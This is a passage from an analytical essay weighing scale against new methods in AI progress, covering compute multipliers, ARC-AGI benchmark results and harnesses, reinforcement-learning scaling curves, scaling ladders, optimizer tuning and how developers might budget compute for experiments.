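| Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025 | Benchmark scores at the frontier | 6 times | 1–50 |
| Epoch AI's review | All training, best guess | 10 times | 2–50 |
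| MIRI | Catch-up on benchmark scores | 16–60 times | 2–200 |

Amodei's guess in 2025 was about 4 times a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

At 10 times a year, one of the higher rates, DeepSeek-V3's training recipe would be about a million times as efficient as that of GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Epoch AI doubts that architecture can explain a gain that large and suggests that much of it came from better data. It gives the example of DistilBERT, a small model distilled from the language model BERT. DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's performance with about 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute spent on BERT.

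The same review notes that models kept improving in a year when training compute grew little. Better data explains this more easily than methods whose value depends on scale do. If better data is the cause, the yearly rates support the architecture-focused view less than their size suggests, because Amodei lists data quality among the things that matter for scaling.

### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

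OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, is more capable than GPT-4.5 but was probably trained with less compute. On the capability scale of Ho, Denain and colleagues, GPT-5 scores 2.65 and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09, a gap of about a year's progress at the frontier. The compute comparison comes from Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), and OpenAI has not published the figures. Earlier GPT models had each used roughly 100 times as much training compute as the one before, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP to continue that pattern.

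Epoch AI attributes the change to post-training, the stages that follow pretraining. Most developers had used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. From around September 2024, new techniques for training models to reason made post-training much more productive. By a rough estimate, these techniques let a developer reach the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the newer post-training could match one with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of older post-training.

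OpenAI could have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, experimental compute and training data to do so, and was under pressure from competitors such as Anthropic, whose models had been better at programming. Epoch AI therefore expected the drop in training compute to be temporary. Laboratories were increasing post-training compute so quickly that it would soon take up much of the total budget, after which further increases would require larger training runs.

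The case contradicts the idea that the model with the most training compute is always the best. It is weaker evidence for pursuing new architectures, because Epoch AI's explanation involves a new way of training, not a new kind of network. GPT-5 also got its score at its high reasoning setting, so some of the gain came from test-time compute, which the comparison of training budgets leaves out.

The final training run also uses only part of the compute that goes into developing a model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5. Most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. A compute multiplier measures the compute a new method saves, but not the compute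 researchers used to find it.

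## Whether scale has delivered the abilities critics said it would not

Most predictions about the limits of scale are too loose to check. LeCun, for example, said that scaling language models will not produce human-level AI, without specifying a date or a test. The AI researcher François Chollet did offer a test in 2019, when he introduced ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles meant to measure how efficiently a system learns something new rather than how much it already knows. Larger pretrained models failed it for years, but the post-training methods that Epoch AI credits for GPT-5's gains later changed the results.

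### Puzzles with new rules

An ARC task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, each up to 30 cells on a side. A rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. For example, every closed loop of blue cells might be empty in the first grid and filled with yellow in the second. Most people would see the rule after two or three pairs and could fill a loop of any shape. The tasks require only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry, and inside versus outside. People take about 30 seconds on each.

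A pretrained model learns patterns that recur in its training text, so more text does little to prepare it for a rule that appears in only one puzzle. The model has to infer that rule from a few examples while its parameters stay fixed. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, argues in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that pretrained models can only retrieve and blend patterns they have seen, unless they also reason or adapt when answering. The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that scores on ARC-AGI-1 stayed below 20% until 2024, despite enormous growth in pretraining budgets. The foundation says that even the newest models did poorly in March 2026 if they answered without reasoning, though it gives no figure. Chollet's narrowest claim, that more pretraining alone would not solve these puzzles, has therefore held up.

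Two other methods did raise the scores. In 2024, competitors reached 53.5% with test-time training, which adjusts a model's parameters on the test puzzles' examples before the model answers. OpenAI then built o1 and o3, models trained to reason at length before answering.

The foundation released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. Its tasks take people about five minutes each. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% in May 2025, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% in July 2026. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 90.4% for Anthropic's model that month, and ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 95.8% in November.

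### Learning from attempts and thinking for longer

Reinforcement learning for reasoning uses problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts each problem several times, and the program marks each attempt 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, then subtracts the average mark. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so each correct attempt gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. Training then makes the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely.

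When all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, no attempt scores above or below the group's average, so the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has only a 15% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts. That is why reinforcement learning works much better on a model that pretraining has already made fairly capable.

Test-time compute is easier to calculate. A dense model with N parameters needs about 2N operations to produce a token, so an answer of T tokens takes roughly 2NT. A model with 70 billion parameters uses about 7 × 10^13 operations to write 500 tokens, and 100 times as many to reason for 50,000 tokens.

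A developer can also have the model try repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, 20 independent attempts give an 88% chance that at least one succeeds. This helps only if something can pick out the right attempt. ARC puzzles suit this method because a program can test a proposed rule on the example pairs. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, the top systems in the 2025 competition repeatedly proposed, checked and revised solutions. However, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that scores typically level off as thinking time increases.

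### Whether returns to reinforcement learning are predictable

The largest published test is *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, in which Khatri, Madaan and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Most of their runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Every 100 training steps, the model made 16 attempts at each of 1,000 held-out problems, and the team recorded the average success rate. They fitted this curve:

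R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the success rate after training compute C, and R₀ is the rate at the start. A is the ceiling, M is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. For their final recipe, ScaleRL, one set of fits gave B ≈ 2. At that value the curve rises like this:

| Compute, as a multiple of M | Share of the total gain |
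|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6% |
| 0.5 | 20% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 80% |
| 4 | 94% |
| 10 | 99% |

The middle of this curve is nearly straight when compute is plotted on a logarithmic scale. A company that had measured only that part could honestly report the log-linear gains that Amodei described, even if the same recipe was close to its ceiling.

For the longest run, the team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and forecast the next 50,000. The results followed the forecast closely. A forecast for a larger mixture-of-experts model, fitted to 16,000 GPU-hours and extended to 45,000, also worked. From three repeated runs, the team estimated the uncertainty in the ceiling at about 0.02.

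These forecasts are much less ambitious than the pretraining ones. They extend a run by a factor of two or three, whereas the ladder study predicted some scores at about 200 times the compute of its largest small run. They also require data from the first part of the large run. Extra compute here meant more passes over the same 53,000 or so problems, so a recipe's ceiling may partly reflect a shortage of new problems.

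The ceilings matter most for the dispute over scale. In one comparison, the software that generated attempts and the software that trained the model rounded numbers slightly differently. Using higher precision in the last layer raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. If the fits are right, no amount of compute would have taken the old recipe to 0.61. But when Khatri and colleagues removed this fix from the finished recipe for the 8-billion-parameter model, the ceiling barely moved, so some improvements matter only when other parts of a recipe are weak.

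Scale also raised the limit on performance. The larger mixture-of-experts model overtook the smaller model using a sixth of the smaller model's reinforcement learning compute. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but raised its final score. Some methods that looked best with little compute fell behind when given more, which the team presented as an example of Sutton's bitter lesson.

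### Games without instructions

A high score on ARC-AGI-2 doesn't prove that a model can learn new rules. A developer can ask a model to invent millions of similar puzzles, then check the solutions automatically and train the model on the reasoning that succeeded. After enough practice, few of the test puzzles are really new to the model. The foundation believes something like this happened, whether or not developers intended it. Its evidence includes a reasoning trace in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched numbers to ARC's colours, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colour code.

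ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the goal. The private games use mostly different mechanics from the public ones, so practising on the public set should help less.

Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. So its statement that people can solve 100% of the games doesn't mean that everyone can solve every game.

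The score also rewards efficiency. If people typically need h actions to finish a level and a model needs a actions, the model scores (h/a)² for that level, up to a limit. A model that takes twice as many actions as a person gets 25%. Later levels count for more.

When ARC-AGI-3 was released, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. The first level of a five-level game is worth a fifteenth of that game's total, so Opus 4.6 would have earned about the same score by finishing only the first level, with human efficiency, in 4 of the 55 games used to test commercial models. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports lower scores for the next models, 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7.

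Scores then rose quickly and also came to depend on the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and returns its moves. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra come from The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives most of the later figures.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
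|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The Standard harness discards a model's reasoning after each move, except for the notes the model writes down. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses the history when it gets long. OpenAI had called for this approach in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

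ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies because it treats them all alike. The adapter is arguably fairer for comparing models with people, who remember what they were thinking. Scores from the two setups are not comparable, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compare Astra's adapter score of 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's Standard score of 7.8%. With the Standard harness for both models, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, still a very large gain in about two months.

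These results contradict two recent claims. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* concluded from an early version of the games that even systems good at static puzzles lacked the autonomous learning central to human intelligence. ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people, even when the models won, and acknowledges that this expectation was wrong. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the typical successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

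Astra was efficient with actions but expensive to run. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game if it played each of the 55 games once. Human testers cost about $13 per game before bonuses.

### Who can claim the gains

Critics can say that developers had to change the method. Years of larger pretraining runs did not solve ARC-AGI-1, and progress came when models began to reason or adapt at answer time. This counts against Gwern's 2020 version of the strong scaling hypothesis, according to which developers could just keep training larger networks.

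Defenders of scale can say that nobody had to replace the network. Reinforcement learning adjusts the parameters of an ordinary pretrained model, and test-time compute runs that model for longer. Both are general methods of the kind Sutton favours, and both now use much more compute. Khatri and colleagues note that OpenAI used more than ten times as much reinforcement learning compute for o3 as for o1. Amodei's version of the hypothesis holds up better than Gwern's because it always allowed for a new objective.

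That growth required little compute at first. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used only 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Multiplying the reinforcement learning compute by ten would raise total training compute by about a third. Multiplying it by ten again would more than triple the new total.

Astra's results fit neither account neatly. On the Standard harness, its score rose from 17.5% at low reasoning effort to 62.7% at the maximum, which looks like a benefit of more test-time compute. But it scored higher with reasoning switched off (35.2%) than at low effort, and the maximum setting cost the least to run of the six, presumably because Astra wasted fewer moves once it had worked out how a game worked. With the adapter, it scored 96.7% even with reasoning switched off. On games that it solved with both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49%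 fewer tokens. So most of the 37-point gap between the harnesses came from better use of memory, with less compute.

The annual competition gives clearer evidence for the role of method, because entrants work under strict compute limits. The best score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. According to the winning team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, its system ran offline on open-source AI. But entrants can start from open models that other organisations trained at great expense, so the limits don't cover all the compute behind the result.

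While playing, Astra recorded objects, rules and plans in a compact shorthand of its own, which ARC Prize describes as a symbolic world model. In another setup, with access to a computer, it wrote small programs to parse the board and search for moves. Marcus can say this confirms the value of symbols, and LeCun the value of world models, but neither can easily maintain that a language model is unable to build and use them, at least in a simple game.

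Nobody can yet tell how much of the rise in score from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra came from scale and how much from method, because ARC Prize publishes what a run costs but not how much compute was used to train the model. OpenAI may also have trained Astra on similar games. It had almost six months after the release of ARC-AGI-3 to generate them, and there is no way to tell from the score alone whether it did.

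The tests also keep changing. AI systems took five years to beat ARC-AGI-1, little more than one to beat ARC-AGI-2, and about six months to beat ARC-AGI-3. Faisal reports that the foundation plans a fourth version for early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas. A critic who replaces each test once it is beaten can never lose the argument, although the foundation did say from the start that a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would not prove general intelligence.

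### What critics say is still missing

#### Learning from few examples

Once trained, the best models now learn a new game in fewer actions than most people who finish it. Similarly, Amodei told Patel in 2026 that trained models adapt very well to what is in a long prompt. He recalled giving an early model a list of house sizes and prices. The model continued the list by working out a rough linear relationship it had never been taught.

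Learning from few examples during training is much harder. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card, using about 1,000 puzzles, including the examples from the test puzzles. Vakde reports scores of 44% on ARC-AGI-1's public puzzles and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that by December another model trained from scratch, with 76 million parameters, had reached 35.7% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. These scores are good for such small models but far below those of pretrained models. People don't start from nothing either, since an adult brings years of experience with objects and space to the first puzzle.

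#### Learning after release

Sutton and Hooker want a model that keeps what it learns while in use. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure this. On the Standard harness, Astra's notes last only until the end of a game, so a good score shows that it can learn within one game, but not that it would do better at a new game after playing 50 others.

The 37-point gap between the harnesses shows how much a model can gain from keeping its reasoning for a few hundred moves, but it isn't evidence about keeping a lesson for a month. A suitable test would give one copy of a model a long series of related games, let it keep whatever it had learned, and compare its later scores with those of a fresh copy.

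#### Reliable transfer

Whether skill at one kind of task carries over to another depends heavily on the model. The leading systems now score above 90% on ARC-AGI-2 and, with the adapter, on ARC-AGI-3. Others do well only on the older puzzles. ARC Prize gives these scores:

| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October version) | 78.1% | 5.8% |
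| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61.3% | 2.8% |

Some of this gap may come from the harness, since GPT-5.6 Sol also did badly when it lost its reasoning after each move. But a model that scores about 80% on one test of new rules can still score less than a tenth of that on another.

Reinforcement learning can produce the same pattern within mathematics. In some runs by Khatri and colleagues with small batches of problems, scores on outside benchmarks stopped rising early while scores on held-out problems from the training collection kept improving. Larger batches avoided this. The main recipe's scores on AIME, which was not in the training collection, rose steadily with compute, so gains transfer to similar problems when the settings are right.

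Patel asked Amodei why companies build separate training environments for programs such as Slack if models can learn on the fly. Amodei answered that he thinks broad training leads to general ability. He was least certain about tasks that are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. The ARC Prize Foundation, on the critics' side, sees the same limit. It argues that reasoning models can automate a field only if they already know enough about it and can get exact feedback on their answers.

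Amodei says that training on checkable tasks already improves performance on tasks that can't be checked, but he gives no figures. The ARC games can't measure this effect because they are checkable themselves, with fixed rules and a definite way to win. User reports are only anecdotal. The blogger thezvi, for example, judged in *AI #197* that GPT-6.2 Astra was more intelligent than its predecessors but less useful in many ways.

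## What each view recommends to researchers

Before training a large model, a developer must decide how much compute to use for the run and how much for finding a better recipe. Past benchmark scores can't show the best split, because nobody outside the laboratories knows how much of the latest gains came from scale. The large developers devote compute to both and use scaling laws to decide which changes to keep.

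### How small runs decide the recipe

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes the procedure in unusual detail. The company wanted to train a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 35 billion parameters per token. It first designed a "ladder" of smaller versions, the smallest of which uses 365 million. A fixed rule sets each version's width from its number of layers, so all the versions have the same proportions.

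To test a proposed change, the team does four things:

1. It trains the current recipe at several sizes, with the same number of tokens per parameter each time.
2. It fits a power law with a floor to the losses.
3. It trains the changed recipe at the same sizes.
4. For each of those runs, it works out how much compute the current recipe would need to reach the same loss, and divides this by the compute the run used.

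The result is the compute multiplier at each size. If the advantage persists at larger sizes, researchers add the change to the recipe, and the next proposal has to beat the improved version. According to a blog post by Arize, which sells AI monitoring software, the final version was 69% more efficient after four generations of the design.

A ladder takes little compute compared with the final run. Microsoft tests most architectures at 100 to 200 tokens per parameter. At 150, the six rungs up to 6.1 billion active parameters take about 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP in total by the 6ND rule. Pretraining the final model on 30 trillion tokens took about 6.2 × 10^24, so a full test uses less than 1% of the final run's compute, and the largest rung accounts for nearly 60% of that. For one comparison of expert layouts, the team used only the four smallest rungs, which would take about 0.14% of the final run's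 compute. Lourie and colleagues calculate a similar split for a general case, where the best plan has many runs at the small sizes but uses most of the compute on a few runs at the size nearest the target.

Microsoft judges changes by loss on nearly 40 private collections of text. Coding counts for half of the total, and science and mathematics together for 35%, so a better recipe is one that suits Microsoft's priorities. The team avoids ordinary benchmark scores partly because they depend on trivial details. In MBPP, a set of programming problems, the shared prompt and the problem statements use different line endings, and a model's training data can affect how well it handles the mismatch. Loss is less sensitive to such details, but choosing a recipe by loss can also lead to the wrong choice. In *ArchSpace* (2026), a study of language model designs, the recipe with the lowest loss did not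 have the highest benchmark score.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar ladder for Beam, an open model with 23 billion active parameters. The company found little useful signal in models with fewer than half a billion active parameters. It also ignores efficiency changes of less than 5%, because random differences between runs can produce them. Measurements have to be precise because, at a scaling exponent of 0.18, a 5% compute saving corresponds to a difference of less than 1% in reducible loss. Reflection occasionally combined many proposals and trained the next-largest model in the ladder to see whether the gains held when combined. This precaution is sensible because gains overlapped so much in the MIT experiments on past progress.

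Beam's loss matched the forecast from the ladder, which covered four orders of magnitude in compute. But a final run often differs from the ladder runs in more than size. Microsoft's final model was trained on about 865 tokens per parameter, several times as many as the models in its architecture tests. One run in *ArchSpace* used about 130 tokens per parameter, 13 times as many as the longest ladder run at that size. Its final loss was about 1% lower than forecast, and even a small error in loss corresponds to a large error in compute.

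### Why settings have to change with size

The best settings for a small model are usually wrong for a large one. In *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), the best learning rate fell from 0.016 to 0.008 as networks grew from 8 layers to 24. Setting the rate too high also hurt deeper networks more. Raising it from its best value to 0.020 increased the loss by 0.023 nats in the 8-layer network and 0.098 nats in a 20-layer one.

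A developer can't search for the best rate at full size, because every attempt would cost as much as the final run. Reflection instead fitted a rule to its small models:

learning rate = k × N^(−u) × D^(−0.32) × B^0.5

N is the number of active parameters, D is the number of training tokens and B is the batch size. The exponents for D and B come from earlier research, so Reflection had to estimate only k and u. By this rule, training on ten times as many tokens roughly halves the best learning rate. A similar rule sets the weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step.

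Another approach, μP, keeps the best learning rate the same as a network gets wider. It rescales the starting parameters and the learning rate in each layer so that one training step has about the same effect on a wide network as on a narrow one. A developer can then tune a small model and calculate the large model's learning rate from the result, as *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) explains.

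Learning rates transfer imperfectly from small training runs to large ones. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) reports that the best learning rate carried over to wider models but was lower for longer training runs. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) reports that μP's assumptions hold only briefly at the start of training, and that most of the stability after that comes from weight decay.

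Comparisons between optimizers can depend heavily on how well each one is tuned. Several teams had claimed that new optimizers train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the usual choice. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven optimizers after carefully tuning each one. Adjusting only the learning rate of a popular AdamW baseline made training up to twice as fast, a gain as large as those claimed for most of the new optimizers. No rival was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, and the speedup from the best ones shrank with model size, to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters.

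In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that Muon and two related optimizers stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters when the learning rate and weight decay were rescaled correctly. When these settings were rescaled incorrectly, the advantage disappeared as models grew. Qiu, Chen and colleagues suspect that poor settings at large sizes explain the shrinking gains in other studies.

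Bad settings may not be the whole explanation, because Wen and colleagues also fitted rules for adjusting the settings to model size. Their figure of 1.1 comes from models trained on eight times the Chinchilla amount of data, while Qiu and colleagues tested compute-optimal training. Muon was the best optimizer when there was less data relative to model size, but two others overtook it at the higher ratio. A developer who trains a small model on a lot of text, as most now do, therefore can't count on 1.4.

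Wen and colleagues found that the loss curves of two optimizers sometimes crossed late in a run, as the learning rate fell, so only finished runs give a fair comparison. Microsoft warns that the apparent benefits of new designs and datasets often diminish as compute grows. They can also increase, as they did with model growth.

### How much to spend on experiments

Suppose a developer has a fixed amount of compute, spends a share s of it on experiments and finds a recipe with a compute multiplier of m. Measured against spending everything on the old recipe, the final run is worth

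m × (1 − s)

If experiments take 20% of the budget, the final run gets 80%, so the search is worthwhile only if the multiplier exceeds 1/0.8 = 1.25. At a multiplier of 1.5, the final run is equivalent to a run without the search on 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 times the original budget.

| Share spent on experiments | Multiplier needed to break even | Value of the final run if the multiplier is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
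| 5% | 1.05 | 1.43 |
| 10% | 1.11 | 1.35 |
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.20 |
| 33% | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 0.75 |

Because the two terms multiply, scale and better methods each make the other more valuable. If a developer with ten times the budget can find the same recipe with the same experiments, those experiments take 2% of its compute instead of 20%, and the multiplier needed to break even falls from 1.25 to 1.02. A well-funded laboratory that believes in scale therefore has more reason than a small one to look for better methods.

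The best share depends on how quickly discoveries accumulate. If m grows as R^p, where R is the compute spent on experiments, the final run is worth most when experiments take

p/(1 + p)

of the budget. If doubling the experiments raises the multiplier by 19%, p is 0.25 and the best share is 20%. If doubling them raises it by 41%, p is 0.5 and the best share is a third.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used most of its 2024 compute for experiments. If those experiments served a single final run, that would make sense only if doubling them more than doubled the multiplier, which is hard to believe. A more likely explanation is that a discovery helps many later models. If it improves three runs of equal budget instead of one, using 20% of the first run's budget for the search is worthwhile once the multiplier exceeds just 300/280, or about 1.07.

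### When experiments don't pay

A developer has to pay for experiments before knowing the results. Suppose the experiments use 20% of the budget and either yield a method that makes the remaining compute 1.5 times as effective or yield nothing. On average, they increase the effective compute of the final run only if the chance of success is above 50%. Performance tends to follow the logarithm of compute more closely than compute itself, and by that measure the chance has to be above 55%.

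The multiplier may also shrink as scale increases. If a developer spends 20% of the budget on experiments and measures a multiplier of 1.4 on the ladder, the final run should be worth 1.12 times the whole budget spent on the old recipe. If the multiplier is only 1.1 at full size, the run is worth 0.88 times that budget, and the developer would have done better to use the old recipe.

Some experiments need large amounts of compute. If an improvement becomes visible only at a tenth of the final run's compute, testing it requires one run of that size with the new recipe and another with the old. Together they use a fifth of the final run's compute, before any tuning. Scaling ladders therefore favour changes that help at small scale, which are mostly adjustments to the existing design. A new architecture with a higher scaling exponent but worse performance at small scale could do worse than the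 existing design in every test a developer has the compute to run.

Both sides can accept this arithmetic and still disagree about what the search will find. Those who favor scaling expect developers to keep finding modest multipliers for a recipe that already works. Critics such as Sutton and LeCun want abilities like learning after release, which a ladder that measures loss on fixed text won't reveal.

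### When text, power or money runs short

The calculation assumes that a developer can always turn more compute into a better model. That assumption fails when training data runs short. Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that developers would use up the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032.

Beam is a more recent example of the problem. Reflection assembled 13.7 trillion distinct tokens and repeated some sources to train on 23.8 trillion. On average, it used its code 2.3 times and its English web pages 1.5 times. The survey by Sengupta and colleagues cites a 2023 finding that repeated text remains useful for about four passes, and that most of the benefit is gone by about 16. Four passes over Reflection's whole collection would give 55 trillion tokens, 2.3 times as many as it used. If the model grew in proportion, the run would need about 5.3 times as much compute.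 That increase is small compared with the hundredfold jumps between early GPT models, although a company could also collect more text or enlarge the model without adding any.

Better methods can increase the supply of usable training text. Reflection found that standard web page filters would have removed 80–88% of the technical web text it kept, about 1.8 trillion tokens. It avoided this loss by sorting pages by subject before filtering them. Defenders of scale can count this as more data and critics as a better method, but either way, developers short of text should spend more on such work.

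A shortage of text also changes how to run the ladder. Small models use fewer tokens, so they might train only on fresh text while the final model repeats the same pages several times. Reflection therefore shrinks the text collection for each rung so that every model repeats each source about as often as the final one will. Otherwise, a change that works only on fresh text could look like an improvement.

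Power also limits the largest runs. In 2025, Epoch AI and EPRI, an American electricity research institute, projected that the biggest training runs would draw 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030. Beam is far below that level. Its 6,144 pretraining chips would draw roughly 12 megawatts, assuming 2 kilowatts each, including cooling. Where a site has no power to spare, a better recipe is the only way to get more from a run of a given length. Small experiments can often run elsewhere on older chips. They then take almost no resources from the final run, so even a small multiplier is worth finding.

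Companies now have more competing uses for their money. According to Wen and colleagues, pretraining accounted for over 95% of the cost of training DeepSeek-V3. Beam's pretraining took less than four weeks and used at most 4.1 million chip-hours, but its main reinforcement learning run used about 7.1 million (10,500 chips for four weeks). The comparison isn't exact, because chips do fewer useful operations per hour in some kinds of work than in others. Still, these figures are firmer evidence than Sutskever had when he said that companies may now spend more on reinforcement learning than on pretraining.

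Reflection AI says that scores kept rising with reinforcement learning compute and showed no sign of levelling off. Scores would also rise this way in the middle of an S-shaped curve, so the result gives little guidance on how to spend the next hundred million dollars. A pretraining ladder, which is a series of increasingly large pretraining runs, gives no guidance on whether to spend it on a larger pretraining run or a longer reinforcement learning run, because it doesn't compare the two.

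Developers also pay to run the finished model, so Microsoft typically trains its main models on 500 to 1,000 tokens per parameter, well above the ratio it considers compute-optimal.

### Research with little compute

A university group can test whether a claimed improvement survives a fair comparison, even though it can't test whether a trend continues to 10^25 FLOP. In *Tune the Baseline First*, Xin (2026) used one graphics card and 81 training runs to test a change to the way Muon applies weight decay. When both versions used the same settings, the change appeared to save a lot of compute, with a multiplier of 1.52. After Xin tuned each version separately, the multiplier fell to 1.03 and about 90% of the difference in loss disappeared.

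The remaining advantage grew from 0.0036 to 0.0051 bits per byte of text as models went from 1.9 million to 15 million active parameters. But Xin repeated runs with different random starting points only at the smallest size, and says the data don't support extending the trend to larger models. At the largest size, using settings predicted from the two smaller sizes also worsened results by up to 0.002 bits per byte, a big part of the advantage. These results aren't enough for a developer to decide whether to adopt the change, but they give good reason not to expect a 50% saving from it.

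The survey *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) recommends that researchers report which settings they tried, how many runs each method got and whether the baseline received the same tuning budget, which takes no extra compute. It also recommends testing several model sizes where possible, because a method that improves a model with 100 million parameters may not improve one with 7 billion.

Data-limited training is a good topic for small groups because they can create the shortage by giving a model only a little text. For example, *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) proposes a law for repeated text that researchers can fit with small models. An older formula used a single constant for how quickly repeated text loses its value. In the new law, which fits better, this rate depends on model size and on the number of tokens per parameter.

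The researchers also fitted the law to models of up to 30, 60, 100 or 190 million parameters and used it to forecast the loss of the larger ones. The forecasts were typically off by 5–8%, which is accurate enough to show roughly when repetition stops helping, but far too coarse to choose between two recipes whose losses differ by 1%.

Evaluation needs even less training compute, and large companies have trouble with it too. Microsoft AI found that people have copied nearly every public benchmark to the code-sharing site GitHub many times, usually with solutions. Some data that should have improved only coding also raised scores on tests of obscure general knowledge, which Microsoft attributed to leaked test questions. A small group can write new questions and test them on models that others have released.

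A small group can also check whether a new test is worth using. Bhagia and colleagues found that the benchmarks they forecast badly often had scores that fluctuated between neighbouring saved versions of the same model. A group can spot such noise with little compute by scoring the last few saved versions of an open model. Tests of learning after release are particularly scarce, and a small group could build one without training a large model.

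The remaining option is to work on architectures that probably won't succeed. Suppose an idea has a 2% chance of giving a hundredfold multiplier and otherwise gives no gain. On a logarithmic scale, its expected value equals that of a guaranteed multiplier of about 1.10, which would justify spending up to 9% of a budget on it. A company with a model due in six months may still prefer a guaranteed 10% gain. Public funders and small laboratories can afford to spread their money over many such ideas.

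Early tests of unusual designs can be cheap. HRM-Text, which Chen and colleagues mention, is a billion-parameter model that runs parts of its network repeatedly. Its developers trained it from scratch for about $1,500, and it competes on reasoning benchmarks with open models two to seven times its size. However, they trained it on instructions paired with responses instead of ordinary text, so nobody can tell how much of the result comes from the architecture. A matched run of an ordinary transformer on the same data would cost about another $1,500 and would help show how much the architecture contributes.

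### The hardware lottery

Hooker gives another reason to support unusual designs. In her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*, she argued that a research idea can win because it suits the available chips and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

Neural networks are Hooker's main example. Researchers had worked out most of the essential methods by the end of the 1980s, but the processors of the time were slow at multiplying large matrices, which is most of what a neural network does. Graphics chips do this quickly because video games need similar arithmetic. By her account, Google used 16,000 processor cores in 2012 to train a network that recognised cats, and a year later other researchers did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips. For decades, a sensible researcher could have concluded from the results that neural networks were a poor idea.

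Transformers now have the advantage. Chip companies design their products around the operations that transformers use, and programmers have spent years making those operations fast. Suppose a new architecture needs only a third as many operations to reach the same loss, but existing chips carry them out at a quarter of the speed. Training would take a third longer, so most developers would reject the architecture. With few people using it, chip companies would have little reason to support it.

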